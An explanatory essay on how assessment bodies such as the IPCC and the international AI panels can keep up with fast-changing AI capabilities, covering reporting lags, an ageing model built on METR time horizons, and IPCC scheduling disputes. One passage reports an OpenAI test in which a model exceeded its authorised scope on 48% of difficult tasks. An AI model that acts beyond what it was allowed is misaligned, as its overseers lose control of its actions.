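# How scientific assessment bodies can keep pace with rapidly changing AI capabilities

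## What is a scientific assessment body, and why does its speed matter for AI?

A scientific assessment body is a group of experts with a mandate to judge and summarise research for governments. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which supplies findings to the countries that negotiate under the UN climate convention. Other bodies do similar work on the ozone layer, biodiversity and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). The climate changes slowly enough that a report can take years to write and still be current when it is published. AI models change within months, so an assessment of them can be out of date on the day it appears, and a government that relies on it may write rules for systems that stronger ones have already replaced.

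### What an assessment is

In 2007 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, compared eight assessments of global environmental change. It defined assessments as "collective, deliberative processes" in which experts examine and combine scientific findings to answer the questions their users need answered. Unlike an ordinary literature review, which can take up any question that interests the reviewer, an assessment addresses questions that matter to someone with a decision to make. The committee added that discussion between experts and officials can influence decisions as much as the report does, and that some assessments never produce a report.

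Assessors do little or no original research. According to a statement summarised by IISD, an environmental policy institute, the IPCC does none, and its authors work from the existing literature, most of it peer-reviewed. But the US national assessment of climate impacts, which came out in 2000, also used the latest runs of climate models. The experts add a judgement of how good the evidence is. In its procedures for preparing reports, the IPCC (2013) tells authors to use "calibrated uncertainty language", a standard way of stating confidence based mainly on the strength of the evidence and how far the literature agrees. Authors must also set out rival views that have significant scientific support.

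Unlike a regulator, a scientific assessment body cannot ban a product, license it or fine its maker, and it usually does not even recommend policy. The IPCC (2013) asks in its governing principles for reports that are "neutral with respect to policy". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes no specific policy recommendations, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its role as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" in its July 2026 *Preliminary Report*. The usual reason, given in the National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007), is that an assessment keeps its legitimacy by respecting the boundary between science and policy, so experts should prescribe policy only when their sponsors have clearly asked them to.

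An assessment also differs from a company's own safety report. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve AI companies that published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Such documents can contain information that nobody outside the company has, but the people who write them work for the company whose product is in question. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that developers largely design the safety tests of their own systems, and that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. An assessment body can use a company's results as evidence, but its job is to weigh them against all the other evidence, including results from rival companies and independent researchers.

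### From mandate to publication

The IPCC's process is the model that other bodies copy and adapt, as Scholes, Schreiner and Snyman-Van der Walt (2017) observe in *Scientific assessments*. It starts with a mandate, ideally from a body that can act on the answer. Next comes scoping, in which experts meet to draft an outline. Governments use the outline to decide whether to have the report and to set its scope, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations then nominate possible authors. The panel's elected officers choose among them, looking for a range of expertise, views and regions, and a mix of experienced people and newcomers.

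The authors then write a draft from the literature. Scholes and colleagues, drawing on South African and international experience, estimate that the first near-complete text is ready about six months after an annotated outline is approved. The draft then goes through rounds of review. At the IPCC, outside experts normally get eight weeks to comment on the first draft, and experts and governments together get at least eight weeks for the revised one. Government delegates must then agree on every sentence of the summary for policymakers, a procedure called line-by-line approval. They "accept" the long chapters behind the summary as comprehensive, objective and balanced without debating the wording. After that, the IPCC publishes the report.

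Neither AI assessment includes the approval step. Subject experts read early drafts of the International AI Safety Report. A fuller draft then goes to senior scientists, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel to which 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated a representative. The writers consider the comments and decide themselves what to change. Members of the UN panel agree to a "broad consensus", which does not commit any of them to every point.

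Three terms help measure how quickly an assessment body works. The evidence cut-off is the date after which new studies no longer get into a report. The publication lag is the time from the evidence cut-off to publication. The reporting interval is the time between one publication and the next that replaces or updates it. Bengio and colleagues used evidence that had appeared before December 2025 and published in February 2026, so their lag was about two months, which is very short for an assessment of this size. The previous full edition came out in January 2025, so the reporting interval was thirteen months. Someone who consults a report just before its successor comes out is relying on evidence at least as old as the lag and the interval together. AI can change a lot in that time. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete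 doubled every four to seven months.

### Four kinds of assessment

The IPCC produces full assessments of climate change, generally in three volumes, one from each of its working groups. Its procedure is the most elaborate and the slowest of those compared here. An assessment cycle, which runs from planning one full report to planning the next, lasts years.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that deplete the ozone layer, has standing panels of experts on the atmosphere, on the effects of ozone loss, and on the technology and economics of substitutes. They periodically assess the state of knowledge and answer questions from the treaty's parties. The National Research Council committee thought the technology panel was a particularly effective model for judging technologies. That panel brings in people from private industry.

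Special reports and rapid assessments are meant to give answers sooner. A special report covers one subject, comes out between full assessments, and follows much the same procedure as a full report. A rapid assessment is a short judgement that experts deliver within days to months of an event or request, with less review.

Two international assessments now cover AI. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and its 2026 edition focuses on risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models and agents at a given time. The UN panel, which the General Assembly established in 2025, also covers economic effects, human rights and the benefits of AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the panel.

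### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

An assessment has to be useful as well as quick. The standard way of judging assessments comes from *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), which studied water management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, agricultural research and North Atlantic fisheries. It found that expert information affects decisions only if its audiences think it is credible, salient and legitimate. Credible information meets scientific standards, salient information bears on a choice the reader actually faces, and legitimate information comes from a fair process that took account of the values and interests of the people it affects. Scholars more often cite the journal article that followed, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). The framework is also used outside environmental science. *Scientific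 Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* draws on it, calling the three criteria quality, relevance and legitimacy.

All three are judgements, and different people make them. The National Academies committee separated credibility from legitimacy because scientists judge whether an assessment is credible, much as they would other scientific work, while the wider circle of interested parties judges legitimacy by who took part and whether the process was open and balanced. Peer review will satisfy the scientists but may not convince a government that an assessment is legitimate if its own experts took no part. In the IPCC's early years, developing countries questioned its assessments for that reason.

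Doing well on two of the tests does not make up for failing the third. The usual example is the Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995. More than 1,500 scientists contributed to it, but the governments it was meant for largely ignored it. Cash and colleagues attribute this to a lack of relevance, because the parties to the biodiversity convention had little interest in the questions the assessors asked. Scholes and colleagues say the assessment lacked legitimacy, because no body with the power to act had commissioned it. Both explanations are plausible, and they are probably connected, because without a client the scientists had nobody to tell them which questions mattered.

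Speed helps relevance most, since information that arrives too late (or, as Cash and colleagues note, too early) can fail to influence a decision however good it is. Speed mainly threatens credibility and legitimacy, because outside reviewers need weeks to find mistakes, and bringing in experts from countries that would otherwise have no voice takes time and money. Haste can also damage the content directly. The US national assessment started late and could not choose its climate scenarios in stages, so the teams working on impacts lacked some of the science they needed. The organisers of an assessment of the Arctic climate, by contrast, spent two years on planning alone, and the National Research Council committee praised them for it. Two years of planning is reasonable for the Arctic climate, but a frontier AI report planned that way would have to cover models that did not exist when planning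 began.

The first international attempt at an AI assessment, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), already involved a compromise of this sort. It drew on some sources that had not been peer reviewed, because the field was moving too fast to wait. Its 75 contributors committed to citing only high-quality work, so for these sources their own judgement in effect stood in for that of journal referees. In many places they also avoided confident views because scientists had not yet reached a consensus. This seems a fair way to handle the problem, though readers have to trust the contributors more than they would need to trust IPCC authors.

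Another way to save time is to reuse text that has already passed review. The IPCC does this in its Technical Papers, which don't need approval by governments in session but may contain only material from earlier IPCC reports. The papers keep most of their credibility but can't include anything new, which is a good tradeoff when the subject changes slowly.

Speed can help a scientific assessment's credibility as well as hurt it. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. An expert reading a carefully reviewed report in 2026 would think less of the whole document if it gave the older figure. Assessment bodies also gain or lose credibility as readers learn whether their earlier assessments were right, and in AI readers learn this quickly. A very slow AI assessment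 could therefore be both out of date and less credible.

### The evidence dilemma

Even a perfectly timed report can summarise only existing evidence, which is often scarce for AI. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems are rapidly becoming more capable, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive data may leave their societies exposed to serious damage.

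The UN panel uses the same phrase in its July 2026 report, but mostly to describe the danger of waiting. The panel argues that policymakers need evidence for consequential decisions but may get it too late to decide. If delay were the only danger, the quickest assessment would be the best. But Bengio and colleagues hold that premature rules can also do harm. If so, a fast assessment that gets something wrong can push governments into the mistake it was supposed to prevent, and some of the time spent on checking is worth the delay.

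The evidence on AI and jobs, for example, is thin. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% in relative terms, but Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this contrast to suggest that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That may well be right, but a labour minister in a third country still does not know which result to expect. More years of data would help, but today's young workers would no longer be young by the time those data arrived.

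AI companies have also faced this dilemma. In 2025, several developers could not rule out, from their own tests, that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. Nobody had shown that they would, but the developers added extra safeguards when they released the models.

Researchers need time to find out what AI systems can do and what effects they have, and assessors then need time to collect the findings, judge them and report. A faster assessment body shortens only the second delay. The UN panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". To shorten the first delay, it points to tests of AI systems in changing environments, monitoring of their behaviour after release, and better reporting of incidents. Developers, regulators and independent testers are responsible for most of that work, so how much an assessment body can learn in time depends heavily on whether they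 do it and share the results.

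## How quickly does an assessment of frontier AI go out of date?

How outdated a report on frontier AI gets depends on the publication lag, the time between reports and how fast AI changes, and a short formula connects them.

### A simple model of ageing

If a report has a publication lag of a months and a reporting interval of c months, its newest evidence is between a and a + c months old while the report is current. If some measure of capability doubles every T months, it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/T) by the time the evidence is t months old.

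A recent value for T comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on mainly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

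Suppose an assessment body has a two-month lag between its evidence cutoff and publication, as the International AI Safety Report did in February 2026, and reports once a year. By publication day, a measure that doubles every 3.6 months has already grown by a factor of 2^(2/3.6), or about 1.5. A year later, the factor is 2^(14/3.6), or about 15. If the body reports every three months with the same lag, the latest report's cutoff is never more than five months old, and the factor reaches at most about 2.6.

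The table below gives the growth just before the next report, with a two-month lag in every case. The last column uses a slower doubling time of seven months, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found for the years since 2019.

| Reporting interval | Age of evidence at the end | Growth if T = 3.6 months | Growth if T = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
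| 3 months | 5 months | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 8 months | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| 1 year | 14 months | 15 | 4 |
| 2 years | 26 months | 150 | 13 |
| 7 years | 86 months | 15.5 million | 5,000 |

The bottom row is not a forecast. Kinniment and colleagues put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours. Multiplying that by 15.5 million gives a task that would take one person about 200,000 years of full-time work, and nobody could describe such a task or time someone doing it. The figure is also very sensitive to the doubling time, T. Both doubling times in the table come from real data, yet over seven years their results differ by a factor of about 3,000. We can conclude only that a seven-year-old capability figure is useless as a guide to what AI can do now.

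A body can also use the formula to decide how often to report. If it wants its readers never to be wrong by more than a factor of F, the lag plus the interval between reports (a + c) can be at most T × log2(F). For a factor of two, that limit is 3.6 months, so a two-month lag leaves about seven weeks between reports. For a factor of four, the same lag leaves just over five months.

Cutting a month from the lag before publication helps someone who reads a report just before the next one appears as much as cutting a month from the interval between reports. But a shorter lag also helps someone who reads the report on the day it is published. With a lag of one year, the report would already be off by a factor of ten that day, and publishing more often would not fix that.

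### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR gives the same tasks to people and to AI agents. The people are contractors with about five years' experience on average, and METR usually defines a task's length as the average time that the successful ones take. An agent attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task, and the time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks per model.

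A two-hour time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also doesn't mean the agent has an even chance of completing every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

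The doubling time seems to be more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for the uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. This mostly favours the ageing model, which uses only the doubling time. However, the doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger contractors tended to get the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

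The choice of tasks and start date matters more. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The doubling time was 196 days counting from 2019 and 89 days counting from 2024. Over fourteen months, that means growth of about 4.5 times with the 2019 start date, 9.5 times with 2023 and 28 times with 2024, so the "15" in the table is best read as "between 5 and 30". Over five months the range is 1.7 to 3.3 times, so an error in T also matters less for a body that reports quarterly.

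Evidence on the longest tasks is thin. In its January collection, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the others take. In March, Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gave the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, so the 12 hours from February can't be compared directly with the 27 hours from November. Doing so would give a doubling time of nearly eight months, more than twice as long as Kinniment and colleagues found.

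T isn't constant either. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) looked at how well 13 OpenAI models predicted text from the company's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of the training data. The error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This error is a different measure from the time horizon, so a sevenfold speedup in one does not imply a sevenfold speedup in the other. But a body that sets its reporting interval by last year's pace could easily find it too long.

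### Why one measure cannot stand for all capabilities

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Unlike the work in most jobs, they are self-contained and a computer can score the answers. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

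The November update also included tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports a similar result at the research group Epoch AI. Hong gave real tasks from Epoch's work to six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index. None of the models met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

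AI performance on real work may also change at a different speed from benchmark scores. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If that holds, T for everyday research work is well above 3.6 months, and findings about it will stay current for longer. However, a few months of data from one company are not enough to establish this, and Naam criticizes other people's extrapolations more than METR's own measurements.

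A deeper problem is that equal increases in time horizon may not mean equal increases in capability. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI systems have nearly as much trouble with a task that takes a person 2 minutes as with one that takes 30. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI has equal steps the way a thermometer does. On this view, a time horizon 15 times as long does not mean an AI 15 times as capable, and the table shows only how out of date one number has become.

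The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines roughly 40 benchmarks into one score, has risen by 15.3 points a year since April 2024, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. At that rate, evidence fourteen months old is about 18 points behind. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the autumn 2026 scores as 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap of only 4 points between the three. People who read an annual report shortly before the next one is published could easily find nothing in it about any model near the top.

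### The UN panel's figures five months later

The UN panel's July 2026 report offers a way to test this reasoning. Its benchmark chart stops at April or May, so the figures were two or three months old at publication and seven or eight months old by early December. With a doubling time of T = 3.6 months, time horizons should have grown about four- to fivefold between the end of the chart and early December.

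The panel cited a doubling time of four to seven months, and by November the estimate was 3.6 months. Only part of this small change is due to the assessment ageing, because METR had already published its 89-day figure in January. The panel also wrote that, if the trend continued, agents would soon complete tasks that take human programmers "days or weeks". By November the time horizon was 27 hours, which is more than three working days, so agents could already complete tasks that take days, at least in half of their attempts.

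The mathematics figure is harder to update. The panel's 88% on FrontierMath was for Tiers 1 to 3. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on a revised version of Tier 4, a separate set of harder problems. Saying that FrontierMath had risen from 88% to 98% would be wrong, because the scores are for different problems, and would also understate the progress. A model that solves nearly all of the hardest tier presumably has little trouble with the easier ones, though this is an inference from the Tier 4 score.

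Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, raises a similar difficulty. The panel reported that the best score had climbed from 8% to 45% in 16 months. By mid-November, Artificial Analysis was using a benchmark called HLE-Diamond, on which it ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Nobody can convert a ranking on HLE-Diamond into a percentage on the full exam, so the November ranking does not update the 45% score, which dates from the spring.

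A fourth figure went out of use. The panel reported that the best models answered about 95% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped that test from its index because models had saturated it. The company had been delaying changes to keep the index stable, but decided that frontier models were improving too quickly to wait for the next full version.

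The formula does not work well for scores like these, because a percentage can't keep growing by the same factor. A score of 88%, for example, cannot double. Testers also switch to a harder test once models come close to 100%, so a reader who wants to update an old score may not find a newer result on the same test.

### What ages quickly and what ages slowly

Costs and rankings go out of date as fast as scores. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. By 17 November, its GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra on the Artificial Analysis index at about 15% of the cost per task. An assessment published that day using two-month-old data could have overstated the price of that level of performance more than sixfold.

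Reports of particular incidents and measured rates of bad behaviour also age quickly. In response to what it calls the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its authorised scope. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A report that gave the 48% figure would have misdescribed the next model. The UN panel's broader finding, that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions, is still correct, because a perfect result on one test is not a guarantee.

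The same is true of the panel's account of why language models make things up. Models learn to vary sentences, for instance by changing a name, a place or a tense, and most of these changes keep a sentence fluent, though far fewer keep it true. Any published error rate soon goes out of date because better models make fewer mistakes. The advice not to mistake confident wording for accuracy lasts much longer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that are easy for people. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged about 86% when they had to answer four related versions of a question correctly every time.

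Findings about institutions go out of date more slowly still. The panel notes that single companies hold at least 80% of the world market at several steps in making AI chips, and that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. It also says that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid change. New chip factories take years to build and expert staff take years to train, so most of this will probably still be true a year after a report is published. The weaknesses in testing that the panel describes, such as models memorising published answers, have also persisted through several generations of models.

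Careful wording can make a finding safer to use when AI is changing quickly. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents beat human researchers on work of up to two hours but did worse at eight hours. The panel warned that models had improved since and called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". A statement that AI cannot do something may become false within months, and a government might by then have planned around the supposed limit, whereas a statement that AI has done something stays true. The panel lists complex, multi-step projects among current limitations. Hong's results suggest that this limitation still partly held in November, but any statement of it needs a date.

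### Effects on society

Governments often care more about how AI affects patients, pupils and workers than about what a model can do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations, which change more slowly, will set the pace of social change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They also want research into how to make trials faster.

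If they are right, findings about effects stay useful much longer than benchmark scores. For example, the UN report describes a 2025 experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. A standard chatbot improved results in mathematics practice by 48%, but students who had relied on it did worse in a later assessment. A tutoring system that gave guided hints raised practice results by 127% and reduced the later harm. A newer model would probably change both percentages, but it seems less likely to change the lesson that students learn little when AI does the work for them.

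But some effects arrive almost at once. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Wide use is not the same as economic change, but it is enough to expose many people to a fault. Cybersecurity can change just as fast, because someone with a new model can look for software flaws without waiting for an institution to reorganise. The panel reports that Mozilla fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month in its Firefox browser in 2025, and 423 in April 2026 after it started using advanced models. An annual chapter may well be frequent enough for AI in schools, but for software vulnerabilities it could miss a change of that size for most of a year.

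## Why does a full IPCC assessment take six to seven years?

The IPCC's first assessment took 21 months, from the panel's opening session in November 1988 to the last report in August 1990. Every cycle since then has taken longer than the one before, based on the dates in a *Q&A* on the panel's current troubles from Carbon Brief, a climate science and policy news site. The second and third took about four years each, the fourth five and a half, and the fifth six and a half. The sixth (AR6) ran from October 2015 to March 2023, almost seven and a half years. Governments want to finish the seventh (AR7) by late 2029, which would make it the first to be shorter than its predecessor.

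### The sixth assessment step by step

AR6 consists of three volumes and a synthesis report. Working Group I wrote the volume on the physical science of the climate, Working Group II the one on impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III the one on mitigation, or limiting emissions. The table follows the science volume, which came out first. The table's dates come from the IPCC's account of the drafting, its page on the authors and its *Sixth Assessment Report Fact Sheet* (2021).

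| Step | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the cycle to scoping meeting | October 2015 to May 2017 | 19 months |
| Governments approve the outline | May to September 2017 | 4 months |
| Nomination and selection of authors | September 2017 to January 2018 | 4 months |
| Authors prepare the first draft | January 2018 to April 2019 | 15 months |
| Experts review the first draft | 29 April to 23 June 2019 | 8 weeks |
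| Authors revise | June 2019 to March 2020 | 8 months |
| Experts and governments review the second draft | 2 March to 5 June 2020 | 14 weeks |
| Authors revise (evidence cut-off on 31 January 2021) | June 2020 to May 2021 | 11 months |
| Governments comment on the summary | 4 May to 20 June 2021 | 7 weeks |
| Authors prepare for the approval session | 20 June to 26 July 2021 | 5 weeks |
| Line-by-line approval | 26 July to 6 August 2021 | 12 days |

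The IPCC published the volume on 9 August 2021, three days after the session ended. The other two volumes went through the same steps some months later and came out in February and April 2022. The synthesis report, which combines the three volumes with the cycle's special reports, was due in September 2022, but governments did not adopt it until 19 March 2023.

The science volume had 198 authors and 36 review editors, all volunteers. The editors' job was to make sure that the authors considered every substantive comment. The volume cites more than 14,000 publications. Reviewers sent 23,462 comments on the first draft and 51,387 on the second, and governments sent 3,158 on the final draft, for a total of almost 400 comments per author. Across all three volumes, 743 authors and editors dealt with nearly 186,000 comments on the first two drafts.

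### Where the time goes

The science volume took 70 months from the start of the cycle. Planning and choosing the authors took 27 months, and writing and revising took 34. Drafts were out for comment for less than seven months in total. The approval session, which outsiders hear most about, lasted less than two weeks.

Dropping the line-by-line approval session and the round of government comments before it would have saved the IPCC about three months out of 70, so approval is not what makes the process slow. An assessment body that wants to be much faster has to plan faster, or write something shorter with fewer people.

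The COVID-19 pandemic caused some of the delay in AR6. The second review was due to close on 26 April 2020, but the IPCC kept it open for another 40 days. The panel was also busier than usual, producing three special reports and an update to its methods for counting emissions during the cycle. Carbon Brief notes that IPCC documents attribute the length of AR6 to the pandemic and this record number of reports. When the panel changed the schedule, it also moved the evidence cut-off, and the IPCC later reported that the assessment included many papers on cutting-edge research as a result.

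The publication lag was about a fifteenth of the reporting interval. The lag was a little over six months for the science volume and about the same for the other two. The government stages took up about half of the science volume's lag. The reporting interval was close to eight years, because the previous volumes had come out in 2013 and 2014. If the next science volume appears in May 2028, someone who consults the current one the day before will be relying on evidence more than seven years old, and only about six months of that age will be due to the lag.

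This lag is tolerable for climate science, but a measure of AI capability that doubles every 3.6 months would more than triple in that time alone.

The six-month figure also slightly understates the delay, because a journal has to accept a paper before the cut-off, and journals are slow. For the impacts volume, the IPCC (2021) required papers to be submitted by 1 November 2020 and accepted by 1 September 2021. When the volume was published in February 2022, even its newest study had therefore been written at least 15 months earlier. The synthesis report is further behind because it is based on the three volumes. Its physical science was more than two years old when governments adopted the report.

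### What the slow process buys

The most obvious gain is wide review. The IPCC says that 1,891 experts and 47 governments reviewed the science volume. That many reviewers find errors a small team would miss. They also make the report harder to attack, because critics who had two chances to comment on a draft can't easily complain later that they weren't consulted. But about three quarters of the panel's 195 member governments sent no comments, and many may have lacked the staff to read drafts of this length.

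The long process also gives authors time to agree on how sure they are of each main finding. The science volume's authors and editors came from more than 60 countries; 41% were from developing countries and economies in transition, and 63% had never worked on an IPCC report. To settle on one level of confidence for each finding, a group this varied has to read the same evidence and argue about it. Readers who don't know the field can then tell a firm finding from a tentative one.

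The approval itself then turns the authors' summary into one that governments have agreed to. The synthesis report opens with the statement that human activities have "unequivocally caused global warming", according to *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service with access to the panel's closed meetings. Delegates, including those from major oil exporters, agreed to that statement by consensus. A government can still ignore the finding when it makes policy, but it is in a weak position to dispute it.

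The Paris Agreement requires countries to take stock of their collective progress every five years, and the first "global stocktake" ended in 2023. IPCC authors took part in its workshops. Bill Hare, who heads the research institute Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that they were able to push back when countries made arguments that the reports did not support, and so establish that national pledges fell well short of the 1.5°C goal.

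### Does approval weaken the text?

Governments try to use the approval session to remove text they dislike, which is the usual objection to it. Quartz's *The world's top climate negotiators can't end a meeting*, drawing on the Bulletin's reporting, describes the session on the synthesis report, which ran two days over. Saudi Arabia resisted Finland's proposal to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Norway weakened language on cutting emissions. China wanted to remove a central finding, that carbon pollution must fall by two thirds in 12 years to hold warming to 1.5°C, although it was willing to leave the numbers in a chart.

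These examples are less damning than they look. Finland wanted to make the text stronger, so governments push in both directions. China objected to a sentence, and the evidence behind it would have stayed in the report even if the sentence had been changed or cut. Delegates also cannot edit the long chapters. A government can make a finding less prominent, which is a smaller power than changing the science but still matters because most officials read only the summary.

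The net effect is harder to judge. The Bulletin's reporters can follow the main negotiations but not the small "huddles" where delegates work out difficult wording, so their accounts show what each country asked for more reliably than who gave way and why. My reading would be wrong if huddles regularly removed findings the authors thought essential.

### The dispute over the seventh assessment

Governments also control the calendar, and in the current cycle this has caused more trouble than approval has. AR7 began in July 2023. In Istanbul in January 2024, the panel agreed to produce three volumes again and to finish the synthesis report by late 2029, but it set no dates for the volumes. It failed again to set them in Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima and Bangkok, whereas in earlier cycles governments had settled the dates within two years of starting. The IPCC's *Progress with the timeline of the Seventh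 Assessment Report (AR7)* (2026) covers each session up to March 2026.

Countries disagree over whether all three volumes should be ready for the second global stocktake, which is due to end in November 2028. According to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026), many developed countries, small island states and least developed countries want the volumes in 2028, while Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted. Supporting the 2028 date, Vanuatu said that a delay would deprive countries of scientific information ahead of key meetings, and the Netherlands said that reports delivered after the stocktake would be significantly less useful for policy.

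The second group mostly argues from fairness. Its members say poorer countries have few experts to read long drafts and would be overwhelmed by overlapping reviews of different volumes. A later evidence cut-off would also help researchers in the global South, who find it harder to publish in academic journals. Patricia Nying'uro, who handles IPCC matters for Kenya, said the faster schedule left developing countries too little time to do and publish research. Saudi Arabia and Russia add that the IPCC's job is broader than supplying the stocktake.

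The faster schedule seems tight but not unprecedented. A science volume in May 2028 would come 58 months after the start of the cycle, which is less than in AR5 or AR6 but the same as in AR4. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), written for a network of campaign groups, calls the schedule an unprecedented compression because the panel selected authors only in August 2025. That would give them 33 months, against 43 in AR6, but the AR6 period included the pandemic.

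The two sides are also closer than the length of the dispute suggests. At the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa, delegates reduced seven proposals to four:

| Option | Science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

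Option 3, the slowest, follows submissions from Saudi Arabia and India. It would release the science volume at the same time as Option 1, but the impacts volume nine months later and the mitigation volume ten months later. Even under the faster options, only the science volume would be out before the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. The other two could inform only the political phase that follows. Matti Goldberg of the Woodwell Climate Research Center, a former official at the UN climate secretariat, told Carbon Brief that this was "already kind of late".

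The dispute over the schedule is probably about more than logistics, since it has lasted three years and concerns only ten months. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, sees clear obstruction by countries that would rather not have the reports on time, but also thinks some of the comments on inclusion are legitimate. The fairness argument is less persuasive because many of the poorest countries are on the other side.

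The dispute over the timeline has itself kept small delegations out of the negotiations. The Hangzhou session overran by more than 30 hours, and Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China* reports that many delegates from small island states and least developed countries had to leave before the final decisions. In Bangkok, governments added the timeline to the agenda on the first day. Because it had not been on the provisional agenda, some countries with little money had stayed at home and others had come without permission to negotiate on it.

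The mismatch between the two calendars is older than AR7. Bomzan writes that as early as 2017 the panel considered how to fit its cycle of about seven years to a stocktake held every five. It looked at shortening the cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with an update halfway, or keeping it at seven and adding special reports aimed at the stocktake. The task group that examined these options could not agree on one either.

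### Money and the American withdrawal

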